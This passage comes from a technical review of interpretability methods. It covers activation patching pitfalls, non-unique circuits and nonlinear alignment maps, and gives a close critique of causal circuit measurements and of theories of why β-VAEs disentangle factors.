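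This is one of the clearer accounts of how a trained language model handles two factors from layer to layer, but it is incomplete. Marks and colleagues accepted a faithfulness of only 0.21 in both models to keep the circuits small enough to label by hand (86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma). They also looked for latents that affect the choice of verb, which doesn't establish whether the directions for number and structure are at right angles.

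Labels for latents can also mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes latents that respond to similar text and promote similar words but have different causal effects. In a preliminary test, a language model was better at picking the latent that would steer a prompt when also given information about the latents' downstream connections, but still made many errors. The review also notes an argument from toy models that the weights between latents in superposition partly reflect how much their directions overlap, so a strong connection may not be part of the computation.

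### Patches that create their own route

A patch can put a network into a state that no input produces. Suppose two units hold the cosine and sine of an angle, so their activity always lies on a circle of radius 1. If the source activity is (1, 0) and the base activity is (0, 1), replacing the first unit's value gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and matches no angle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that exhaustive patching of single coordinates produces such states unless the natural activity fills a box aligned with the axes. They also find that three common methods, including a version of DAS, move activity away from its natural distribution.

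Unnatural activity created by a patch is harmless if the unnatural part lies in directions that later layers ignore. It is a problem if it activates connections that are inactive on real inputs, because the patch may then produce the expected answer by a route the network never otherwise uses.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network of three hidden units in which this happens. The network copies a number x to its output. Its hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output. With x = 5 as the source and x = 1 as the base, patching along the diagonal between the first two units changes the hidden activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as it would if the patch had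 replaced the third unit's value with the source's. The patch used the difference between the inputs in the first unit to change the second, which can affect the output but is normally 0.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. DAS identified a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. They then removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. They reasoned that this should make little difference if the direction were sound, but the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with effects of 140.7 per cent before and 127.5 per cent after. Effects above 100 per cent mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

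Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such results as facts about distributed representations. They show that the test also rejects the third unit in the toy network, which alone produces the output. Keeping only the part of its direction that the output weights act on reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8. They add that patching the direction in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the shift in preference more informative than the share of changed answers, because several components often contribute to the same signal.

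The reply shows that the test cannot settle a case alone, but patching the whole component helps. In the toy network, replacing the first two units entirely makes the activity (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so together they do not carry x. Similarly, patching GPT-2's whole MLP raised the preference for the right name by 8 per cent instead of reducing it. The direction inside the MLP may be useful for steering the model, but this result is good evidence that the MLP does not normally pass on the order of the names.

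In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well researchers can detect such cases. They planted hidden routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers did not change. Liu and Chen could switch a route off to see whether a successful patch had relied on it. A common check, which measures how far the patched activity is from natural activity, did not work. On a task about pronouns, it did worse than chance because the patches that used planted routes were often closer to natural activity than the others.

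A check on the later layers did better. It restricts each neuron there to its range of activity in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored from 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

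Liu and Chen also ran the check on unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches seemed to rely on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, they barred a version of DAS from using the most likely directions. It still found patches that worked, and about 30 per cent of its successes on subject–verb agreement relied on neurons outside their natural range. The problem may therefore be rare in ordinary patching and more common when an optimiser searches for any direction that works. But the check misses routes that keep every neuron within its range, so the true rates could be higher.

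### Several circuits that fit equally well

Even if every patch uses a natural route, more than one circuit can pass the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. Each of these 85 had an average of 535.8 possible interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

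Starting from an algorithm also produced many explanations. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms.

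These numbers partly reflect a lenient test. A circuit that works alone may play no part in the full network's answer, and removing it from the network would help reveal this. The number of explanations also fell when one network had to compute several logic functions at once, up to about four. This suggests that a circuit should have to account for more of the network's behaviour. For two factors, it should predict what happens to both outputs when either factor changes. Some ambiguity will remain in networks with redundant parts, where a circuit is accurately described as one of several that can produce the behaviour.

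### Alignment maps that fit any network

DAS allows only rotations of a layer's activity. Dropping this restriction would let researchers find variables that a network stores in nonlinear form, but it would also make a match between an algorithm and a network meaningless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map between activity and variables can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all information about the input and can produce every possible output. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from the activity, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the patch, and set the activity so that the network produces that answer.

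A flexible map can reach high accuracy even when the network does not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used one to reach 100 per cent accuracy on the task with Mary and John in language models with random weights. They also repeated the experiment with matching pairs of objects. Accuracy again dropped in the deeper layers with rotations, but it was nearly perfect in all three layers with a flexible map, which removed the evidence that the first layer separates the two decisions.

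The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. Testing on new inputs helps, but the random language models also passed such a test. A better safeguard is to fix the type of map in advance and run the same search on an untrained network. Even rotations can be too flexible when a layer is very wide. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not manipulate small random networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

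Restricting the map to rotations makes sense for claims about disentanglement, because a rotation is the kind of map that can find a factored representation. If only a nonlinear map can separate the factors, the network may still hold the information, but its representation at that layer is not factored.

### What a circuit leaves open

Circuit analysis can show which components separate the factors, but not why training produced them. In the two-factor network, the hidden layer could have passed x₁ and x₂ on unchanged and the last layer could have done the cancellation, and the outputs would have been the same for every input. Patching can distinguish these two networks because replacing the first hidden unit changes one factor in the original and both in the alternative. But finding out why training produced one rather than the other requires changing the training and checking whether the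 cancellation still appears in the hidden layer.

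## A worked case: circuit measurements on variational autoencoders

Most of the circuit analysis described so far concerns language models. The most direct attempt to apply the same methods to disentanglement is a study of VAEs trained on images, which first appeared in May 2025 and then in a much larger version in 2026. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) extended their image study to tabular data in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*. The image study is worth reading closely because it proposes a specific mechanism for the β-VAE and its results tables are detailed enough to test that mechanism.

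### Four levels of intervention

The larger version covers six designs, five data sets and three random seeds for each combination, which makes 90 training runs. The designs are:

- the ordinary VAE, and the β-VAE with β = 4
- FactorVAE and β-TC-VAE, which penalise statistical dependence between the latents
- DIP-VAE-II, which penalises correlations between them
- VQ-VAE, which replaces the code with the nearest entries in a learned list

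The data sets are dSprites, 3D Shapes, MPI3D (a robot arm holding objects), SmallNORB (toys) and CelebA (celebrity faces). Every network has ten latents.

The researchers intervened on each network at four levels:

1. They changed the input and recorded how the latents responded.
2. They changed one latent and recorded how the reconstruction changed.
3. They used activation patching on units in the encoder.
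4. They applied causal mediation analysis to the parts of the encoder.

The second level tests only the decoder, and the other three test only the encoder. A claim about how the encoder separates size from position therefore needs support from the first, third or fourth level.

### Effect strength, specificity and modularity

Causal effect strength (CES) measures how much a latent changes the picture. The researchers set latent d to a series of values v between −3 and 3, decode each time, and average the size of the change over pictures and values:

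CES(d) = average of ‖Dec(z with z_d = v) − Dec(z)‖.

Specificity measures how concentrated that change is. If qᵢ is the share of the change that falls on pixel i, then

specificity(d) = 1/H(q), where H(q) = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ.

Modularity measures whether different factors affect different latents. The image study computes it by comparing response patterns across factors. Roy and colleagues later gave it this form, for D latents and G factors or groups of inputs:

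M = 1 − (1/D) Σ_d H(P_d)/log G,

where P_d lists the shares of latent d's response that come from each factor. This is the formula for DCI disentanglement with two changes. The shares come from interventions on the input instead of a prediction model, and every latent counts equally, including unused ones.

Of these three measures, only modularity uses the factors. Suppose size and position each affect 100 pixels, with no overlap, and a change of one unit in either factor changes each of its pixels by 0.1. The table compares an axis-aligned code for these pictures with a code rotated by 45 degrees, and with an axis-aligned code for pictures where size affects 400 pixels. Each value is an average over the two latents, computed with a step of one unit and natural logarithms.

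| Code | Effect strength | Specificity | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned | 1.0 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Axis-aligned, size affects 400 pixels | 1.5 | 0.19 | 1 |

Rotating the code mixes the factors completely but does not change effect strength. It lowers specificity, but specificity falls just as far if the factors stay separate and one of them affects more pixels. A latent that controls only wall colour in 3D Shapes would score low on specificity because the walls cover many pixels. Specificity is also unreliable when almost nothing changes. It exceeded 200,000 for VQ-VAE, compared with about 0.19 for the other designs, because the rounding step absorbed most changes to the latents and left only a few altered pixels.

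### The proposed trade-off

On dSprites, the β-VAE had higher DCI disentanglement than the ordinary VAE (0.305 compared with 0.100) but a lower average effect strength (5.02 compared with 8.23). Across designs, the correlation between the two measures was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3D Shapes. The correlation was not significant on CelebA or SmallNORB, although the study's conclusion describes the trade-off as the same in all five data sets.

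The researchers attribute the trade-off to the KL penalty. A heavier penalty makes the network silence some latents, which lowers the average effect strength, and the rest specialise in single factors, which raises DCI. If so, the β-VAE should do badly when there are nearly as many factors as latents, because silencing any latents then leaves too few. The researchers see this in MPI3D, which has seven factors. The β-VAE kept only eight of its ten latents active on that dataset, where an active latent is one with an effect strength above 1.

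This explanation names a cause in training and the change it makes inside the network, which circuit analysis should be able to do. But the study's own count of active latents does not support it well. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the β-VAE disentangled better than the ordinary VAE while keeping all ten latents active. The threshold of 1 for counting a latent as active is arbitrary, and in one dSprites run the weakest latent only just passed it, at 1.06, while the strongest reached 8.40. The penalty may therefore have weakened some latents without silencing them, but that alone does not explain why the strong latents should each take a single factor.

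The prediction about full latents is also untested. Eight active latents are enough for seven factors unless some factors need two, and on SmallNORB the β-VAE kept seven latents active for five factors. A direct test would train the same design with more latents, such as twenty, and check whether the disadvantage on MPI3D disappears. The researchers suggest larger latent layers but used ten latents throughout. Several of the MPI3D networks also had infinite DCI scores, because dead latents produced rows of zeros in the calculation. The table of best models is inconsistent with the main results table on this data set.

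### How much evidence the correlations contain

Each of these very strong correlations is calculated from only four or five points, one per design. By the usual approximation, a correlation of −0.95 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.42 to −1.00 with five points, and the interval includes zero with four.

The points are also less distinct than their names suggest. Chen and colleagues, who introduced β-TC-VAE, split the average KL penalty into three terms and gave each its own weight:

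α · I(x; z) + β · TC(z) + γ · Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ)‖p(zⱼ)).

The first term is the information the latents carry about the input. The second, total correlation, measures dependence among the latents, and the third measures how far each latent's overall distribution is from the prior. With all three weights at 1, the terms add up to the ordinary VAE penalty. The image study used these weights, so its β-TC-VAE has the same objective as its ordinary VAE, apart from error in estimating the terms from small batches. The two models' DCI scores on 3D Shapes, 0.681 and 0.669, differ by much less than the variation between seeds.

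FactorVAE may also have differed little from them on dSprites. When the researchers raised the weight of its special penalty from 10 to 80, DCI stayed between 0.130 and 0.138. They suspect the auxiliary network that estimates the dependence had stopped providing a useful training signal.

A better test keeps the design fixed and changes only β, which the researchers did on dSprites with one seed:

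| β | DCI disentanglement | Effect strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0.137 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.471 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 0.384 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 0.573 | 3.1 |

Effect strength falls with each increase in β. DCI rises overall, but falls between β = 4 and β = 8, where the trade-off predicts a rise. The jump in DCI between β = 2 and β = 4 is also partly due to the choice of seed. Over the three seeds in the main experiment, DCI at β = 4 ranged from 0.157 to 0.471, and the sweep happened to use the highest-scoring seed. With the lowest-scoring seed, DCI at β = 4 would have been only slightly higher than at β = 2. The fall in effect strength is probably real, and repeating the sweep over many seeds would show how closely DCI is related to it.

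### Effect strength and reconstruction quality

Effect strength can fall simply because a network outputs nearly the same blurry image for every input. Changing a latent then barely changes the output, whatever the latent encodes, so a fall need not indicate specialisation. The extension to tabular data gives some idea of how much this matters.

Roy and colleagues trained five designs on four tables (census incomes, credit defaults, bank marketing and wine quality) and on dSprites, with three seeds each, for 75 runs. They grouped related columns, such as those on education, and treated each group as a factor. They also recalibrated effect strength by sweeping each latent over three times its own typical spread instead of from −3 to 3, to avoid testing values that never occur. The typical spread was the larger of the spread of the latent's means μ across the data and its average noise level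 σ.

The correction should be small under strong KL penalties, where they expected it to matter most and considered a spread of 0.1 common. A silenced latent has σ near 1, and an informative one has means that spread out to match the prior, so the typical spread should be close to 1 in both cases.

Across all 75 networks, effect strength correlated with reconstruction error at −0.886. The most extreme case was the β-VAE on the income data, with an effect strength of 0.0003 and an error of 0.951, compared with 0.078 and 0.477 for the ordinary VAE. Roy and colleagues interpret poor reconstruction as part of the mechanism. In their account, a heavy penalty limits the information the latents can carry, so the decoder reconstructs badly and responds weakly. This is plausible, but if it is right, low effect strength is mostly another sign of information loss and adds little evidence about how the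 remaining information is arranged.

They reply that designs with nearly equal error on the credit data still differed in effect strength (0.157, 0.160 and 0.183), and that the designs kept their ranking after a statistical correction for error, though the differences shrank. They also cite nine significant differences between designs on dSprites, where errors were similar. But the tests that found those differences pooled all five data sets, so they do not show that the differences persist when error is similar.

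On dSprites, the extension's measure of disentanglement, which Roy and colleagues expect to match DCI there, was lower for the β-VAE (0.114) than for the ordinary VAE (0.199), the opposite of the order in the image study. One likely reason is the intervention. Roy and colleagues assigned each pixel to the factor that changes it most, then altered "size" by shifting the values of all the size pixels together. But size and position act on the same pixels in dSprites, and shifting a fixed set of them doesn't make the shape larger or smaller, so the networks' responses to the resulting pictures are weak evidence about size.

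The reconstruction errors on dSprites are also hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues describe the pixels as black or white and unscaled, and report mean squared errors of 0.245 to 0.271. A uniformly mid-grey picture would have an error of 0.25. Either they rescaled the pixels, or these networks had barely learned to reconstruct the shapes.

### Reading a change back through the encoder

An earlier method intervenes on latents without counting pixels. In 2022, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues, in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, proposed to decode the altered latents and then encode the resulting picture again. They call the outcome the latent response. If h is this round trip from latents to picture and back, the response of latent k to a change in latent j is

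M²ⱼₖ = ½ · average of |hₖ(z with zⱼ replaced) − hₖ(z)|²,

where the new value of zⱼ is a fresh random draw. A latent that survives the round trip perfectly has Mⱼⱼ = 1, because two independent draws from the prior differ by a squared distance of 2 on average. A silenced latent has Mⱼⱼ = 0. Because the measure is in units of the latents, a small object that moves can count as much as a wall that changes colour.

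To link latents to known factors, Leeb and colleagues restrict the new values to those that occur when only one factor changes. If latent j still responds when only size varies, it helps to control size. They summarise these responses M*, for factor c and latent j, in a causal disentanglement score,

CDS = Σⱼ max_c M*_cj / Σ_cj M*_cj,

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 1 when each latent affects a single factor.

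The method can separate a latent that controls a factor from one that is only correlated with it. In a β-VAE with β = 4 and 24 latents, trained on 3D Shapes, latent 20 had a DCI importance of 0.86 for predicting an object's size, and latent 4 had 0.13. But when only size varied, latent 20 had a response of 0.99 and latent 4 had 0.02. Intervening on latent 20 moved latent 4 by 0.17, while intervening on latent 4 moved latent 20 by only 0.03. Leeb and colleagues conclude that latent 20 controls size and also influences latent 4, which mainly controls shape. Latent 4's DCI importance for size therefore reflects the resulting correlation rather than an encoding of size itself.

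Higher β still improved disentanglement by this measure. With 12 latents, CDS rose from 0.44 at β = 1 to 0.71 at β = 8, and DCI disentanglement rose from 0.30 to 0.66. Because the two scores agree, the improvement is less likely to be an artefact of either one. However, the round trip measures changes in the decoder's output through the encoder, so it misses any change the encoder does not detect. The method also tests one latent at a time, so it misses structure that is not aligned with the latent axes.

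Latent responses also leave the hidden layers unexamined. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* manipulated groups of channels inside image generators and found that the groups were modular to some extent.

### Where in the encoder the separation happens

The image study uses mediation analysis to look for where the separation happens. For shape in a β-VAE trained on dSprites, the mediation strengths were 0.139 and 0.120 in the first two convolutional layers and 0.001 in the third. The values for the other factors were almost the same. The researchers conclude that the convolutional layers extract features useful for every factor, and that the separation happens in the linear step that computes the latents.

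The value of 0.001 cannot describe the whole third layer. Roy and colleagues define the share of an effect that a layer mediates as

(TE − RE)/TE,

where TE is the total shift in the latents when the input changes, and RE is the shift that remains when the layer keeps its original activity. If layers follow one another without bypasses, everything that reaches the latents must pass through each of them. Holding any whole layer fixed then stops the latents from changing at all, so RE is 0 and the share is 1.

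Roy and colleagues found this in the extension, where the shares were close to 1 in every layer of every network. They suggest that the problem did not arise in the image study because the spatial structure of convolutional layers lets some information flow out of sequence. But although information from different parts of an image can take different routes within a convolutional layer, all of it still has to pass through that layer.

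The small values in the image study must therefore come from a narrower definition of a component, or from a different calculation. The first version reported mediation for single channels as well as layers. If 128 channels shared an effect equally, each would mediate 0.8 per cent of it, and the layer would look unimportant even though the network could not work without it. Another table in the larger version lists mediation values between 191 and 589, so the measure does not have a consistent scale. Without a definition of the component, the drop from 0.120 to 0.001 is not evidence that the third layer does less than the second.

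The two versions also disagree about the encoder.

| Measurement | First version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation of shape in the β-VAE's third convolutional layer | 0.613 | 0.001 (dSprites) |
| Modularity of the first two convolutional layers | 1.000 | near 0 (3D Shapes) |
| Modularity of the latents, β-VAE | 0.438 | 0.001 (dSprites) |
| Modularity of the latents, ordinary VAE | 0.051 | 0.132 (dSprites) |

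Training differed between the versions, for example in batch size and number of epochs, and the calculations may have differed too. But a mechanism should hold despite such changes, and here even the order of the two designs reverses. The first version also ranked FactorVAE first for disentanglement, with a score of 0.084 against 0.051 for the β-VAE. It attributed this to a balance between modularity and effect strength. The product of the two had a correlation of 0.94 with disentanglement, but across only three designs.

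Other parts of the first version are harder to use. Its formula for polysemanticity, the tendency of one unit to respond to several factors, cannot give a value below 1, yet the reported values run from 0.49 to 0.84. This version also describes how circuits change during training but shows no measurements from intermediate stages.

Better evidence about the encoder comes from Bonheme and Grzes (2022), in *How do Variational Autoencoders Learn?*. They trained 300 VAEs, combining four objectives, five penalty strengths, three data sets and five seeds, and compared layers between networks. Their main measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA). For two layers' activities X and Y on the same pictures, each centred on zero, it is

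CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

and ranges from 0 to 1. Between β-VAEs trained on dSprites with β = 1 and β = 8, the encoder layers remained very similar, except for those that compute the means and variances of the latents. The same held across objectives. This fits the claim that the penalty mainly changes the last step of the encoder, and it doesn't depend on the mediation values.

CKA ignores rotations, so it gives (s, p) and (s + p, s − p) a similarity of 1. It can also overlook differences in directions with little variance. The earlier layers could therefore arrange the factors differently in the two networks and still look the same. The difference in the latents, however, must involve more than a rotation. A loss of information in some latents would produce it, and Bonheme and Grzes found signs of such a loss at high β.

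An experiment could test the location directly by freezing the convolutional encoder layers of an ordinary VAE (β = 1) and retraining only the final encoder step and the decoder with β = 4. If the latents become as axis-aligned as in a network trained with β = 4 throughout, the penalty does not need to change the earlier layers. Retraining the same parts with β = 1 would be the matched control.

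## Testing the training objective as a cause: why VAEs align with factors

Layer comparisons by Bonheme and Grzes suggest that the penalty in a β-VAE mainly changes the last step of the encoder, but this doesn't explain why that step would give each factor its own latent. The objective doesn't refer to factors, and in its general form, rotating the latents doesn't change its value. Researchers have narrowed down the answer by retraining models after changing the noise that the encoder adds to the latents or the training images.

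### Why unlabelled pictures do not determine the axes

If size and position are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, their sum and difference are also independent. A program that starts from the sum and difference and computes size and position before drawing will produce each picture as often as a program that starts from size and position, so you can't tell from the pictures which pair generated them.

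Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises for any set of independent factors with a probability density. For example, if two factors are spread evenly over a square, one can transform each so that it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair, and then reverse the transformation. The two new quantities are also spread evenly over the square, but each depends on both original factors.

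The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible way of generating pictures, but it allows a method to succeed on pictures with a particular structure if the method favours codes that fit that structure. A complete explanation of β-VAEs therefore has to identify both a bias in the method, which selects one code among many equivalent ones, and a bias in the data, which makes the selected code match the labelled factors.

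In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues measured how reliably common methods make this selection. They trained six kinds of VAE on seven data sets, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each strength. The choice of objective alone explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores, and a run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with a good strength and a poor seed. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the better runs.

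β-VAEs align with factors far more often than expected by chance. A plain autoencoder has no noise and no penalty, so nothing in its training objective favors one rotation of the latent space over another. In Zietlow and colleagues' experiments on 3D Shapes, it had an average MIG of 0.06, compared with 0.60 for the β-VAE.

### How independent noise favours one rotation

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the method's bias to a simplification in the encoder, which adds noise to each latent independently. If the encoder could correlate the noise across latents, it could rotate the code and the noise together without changing the loss. Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers restricted the noise for convenience, hence the "accident" in the title.

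To see the effect, take one picture and consider small changes to its latents. Let Lⱼ be the amount by which the decoded picture changes per unit of latent j, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Noise of spread σⱼ then adds Lⱼ²σⱼ² to the average reconstruction error. Because the noise is independent across latents, these contributions simply add up. When a latent is precise, the part of the KL penalty that depends on its noise is close to −(β/2) log σⱼ². Training therefore has to minimise

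Lⱼ²σⱼ² − (β/2) log σⱼ²

for each latent, and the best noise variance is σⱼ² = β/(2Lⱼ²). The more a latent affects the picture, the less noise it should have. With this choice, the remaining cost is, apart from a constant,

(β/2) Σⱼ log Lⱼ².

This cost depends only on the product of the lengths. Each latent's effect on the picture can be drawn as an arrow in the space of all pictures, and these arrows are the columns of a matrix called the decoder's Jacobian. Rotating the latents changes the lengths of the arrows but not the area they span. For a given area, the product of two lengths is smallest when the arrows are at right angles. The cheapest rotation is therefore one in which the latents change the picture in orthogonal directions. (These right angles are in pixel space, not in the layer itself as in a factored representation.)

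For example, suppose one direction in the latent layer changes the picture by 3 per unit, a perpendicular direction changes it by 1, and the two changes are orthogonal. If the latents line up with these directions, the lengths are 3 and 1, and the loss is (β/2)(log 9 + log 1), or 1.10β. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees makes both lengths √5 and raises the loss by 0.51β, to (β/2)(2 log 5), or 1.61β. If both directions change the picture by the same amount, every rotation gives the same lengths and therefore the same loss.

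Rolínek and colleagues tested the case of equal effects with a linear β-VAE, trained on points from a flat rectangle in three-dimensional space. The factors were the two coordinates within the rectangle. They measured disentanglement with a prediction-based score related to MIG. The score averaged 0.51 when the sides were equal, and the alignment varied from run to run. It rose to 0.76 when one side was 1.2 times as long as the other, and to 0.98 when it was 1.5 times as long.

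With a nonlinear decoder, the training objective can favor aligned latents even when two factors change the picture about equally. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites are two such factors, and the 2017 β-VAE gave each its own latent. To turn bell-shaped latents into evenly spread positions, the decoder has to move the shape further per unit in the middle of a latent's range than near the ends. For most pictures, one latent therefore moves the shape further per unit than the other, which gives the aligned code a lower loss than a rotated one.

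The calculation also suggests why intermediate values of β work best. For small β, a rotation raises the loss by an amount proportional to β. For larger β, the latents become noisy enough that the approximation to the KL penalty fails. Without the approximation, the loss is (β/2) Σⱼ log(1 + 2Lⱼ²/β), and the 45-degree rotation in the example raises it by 0.05 at β = 0.1, 0.79 at β = 4, 0.87 at β = 10 and 0.27 at β = 100. These figures are for a fixed decoder. A real decoder adapts to β, so they show only the shape of the relationship.

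Principal component analysis also yields orthogonal effects. Zietlow and colleagues proved, under the same approximation, that a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder aligns its latents with the principal components of the data, the directions of greatest variance. They expect something similar on a small scale in nonlinear networks, because the noise moves a picture's code only a short distance. So a β-VAE will separate the labelled factors if they happen to be the main directions in which similar pictures differ.

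### Lifting the restriction on the noise

If independent noise selects the axes, allowing correlated noise should remove the alignment. Rolínek and colleagues tested this by training a β-VAE with correlated noise on dSprites, with β still at 4. It scored 0.12, close to the plain autoencoder's 0.09, while the ordinary β-VAE scored 0.33. They also measured how far the latent variables were from having orthogonal effects on each decoder's output. The distance was 0.76 for the ordinary β-VAE, 1.73 with correlated noise, and 1.86 for a random decoder.

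*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) went further and let the noise take almost any shape. Its method passes the noisy latents through a normalizing flow, an invertible network that reshapes one probability distribution into another. The table shows average results, with the MIG scores averaged over ten seeds.

| Data and score | Independent noise | Unrestricted or correlated noise |
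|---|---|---|
| dSprites, score of Rolínek and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| dSprites, MIG, Simon and colleagues | 0.107 | 0.044 |
| 3D Shapes, MIG, Simon and colleagues | 0.228 | 0.062 |

The other four scores that Simon and colleagues computed also fell on both data sets. More flexible noise lets the latents match the independent prior more closely, so the scores should have risen if independence were what separates the factors.

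The flow is a less exact control than correlated noise, because it adds a network that can itself mix the latents. But the two interventions had the same result despite their different side effects. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) adds a comparison across values of β on dSprites, with five runs per setting. Disentanglement broadly increased with β when the noise was independent, but showed no clear trend when the noise could be correlated. So β seems to affect alignment through the restriction to independent noise.

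Simon and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding a preference for orthogonal effects to models that lack one. They trained 720 normalizing flows on artificial data with three, six or nine known factors. Flows trained only to fit the data fit it well but failed to recover the factors. Adding a penalty on non-orthogonal effects greatly improved recovery, which was often nearly perfect even when the factors were strongly dependent. Because the researchers designed the data so that the factors had orthogonal effects, the result shows how much the penalty can help when the data have that property.

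### Changing the pictures but not the factors

Zietlow and colleagues tested the bias in the data, with the experiment that served earlier as an example of a nearly complete causal explanation. They built the altered pictures as follows:

1. They trained β-VAEs from several random starts on the original pictures and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG.
2. They froze both encoders and trained a further network to draw a faint pattern for each picture from its factors. They rewarded patterns that made the picture easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
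3. They added the patterns to all the pictures and trained new networks from scratch.

No pixel changed by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in 3D Shapes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise control had the same limits. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds.

| Method | 3D Shapes: original | Altered | Noise | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
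| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), the only method here that is not a VAE, learns from sequences of pictures by distinguishing the true order from a shuffled one. The alteration did not affect it. SlowVAE also uses information about time, but its score fell from 0.53 to 0.13 on 3D Shapes. The weakness therefore seems to come from the VAE design rather than from a lack of information about time.

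The 3D Shapes result is convincing by MIG, since noise did not lower the score of any VAE. It is less convincing by other scores. For example, the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement fell from 0.73 to 0.43 on the altered pictures, but noise alone lowered it to 0.56, more than half of that drop. On dSprites, noise lowered FactorVAE's MIG more than the designed pattern did, so that comparison does not support the explanation.

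Zietlow and colleagues also retuned each method on the altered 3D Shapes images. Much stronger penalties restored some disentanglement, but only once the networks began to shut down necessary latents, and the researchers excluded those runs.

The experiment shows that small-scale variance can override everything else that might favour the factors. Zietlow and colleagues leave open how often natural images have the convenient structure of 3D Shapes, which matters for any attempt to use β-VAEs on data without known factors.

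### When orthogonal effects identify the factors

A code can have orthogonal effects and still use the wrong factors. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field. Its position can be described by two coordinates along the sides of the field, or by its distance and angle from a fixed point. In both descriptions, changing one number moves the ball at right angles to the direction it moves when the other changes.

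To decide between such codes, Simon and colleagues propose also requiring that every combination of factor values be possible. On a rectangular field, the coordinates along the sides meet this condition, but distance and angle do not, because the largest distances occur only towards the corners. They prove that orthogonal effects and this condition together determine the factors, apart from their order and the scale on which each is measured. The factors may be correlated, as altitude and temperature are, as long as exceptions such as a heated room on a mountain can occur.

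They present this as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which applies when nothing restricts how factors produce pictures. The proof also relies on a technical assumption that rules out certain interactions between factors. According to Allen, Buchholz and colleagues had already shown that orthogonality alone is not enough.

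Allen studies when a code splits the data into statistically independent parts. He proves that, for a smooth decoder and independent latents, this happens exactly when the latents have orthogonal effects and the strength of each latent's effect does not depend on the values of the others.

The factors in dSprites do not meet the condition on strength, because moving a large shape changes more pixels than moving a small one. β-VAEs separate size from position anyway, so they can align with labelled factors that are not independent parts in Allen's sense. One could test how much this condition matters by drawing pictures in which factors always have orthogonal effects and varying only how much one factor's effect depends on another factor.

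### Independence as a rival cause

Before the work on noise, researchers often attributed disentanglement to the pressure towards statistically independent latents, which comes from the total correlation term in the KL penalty.

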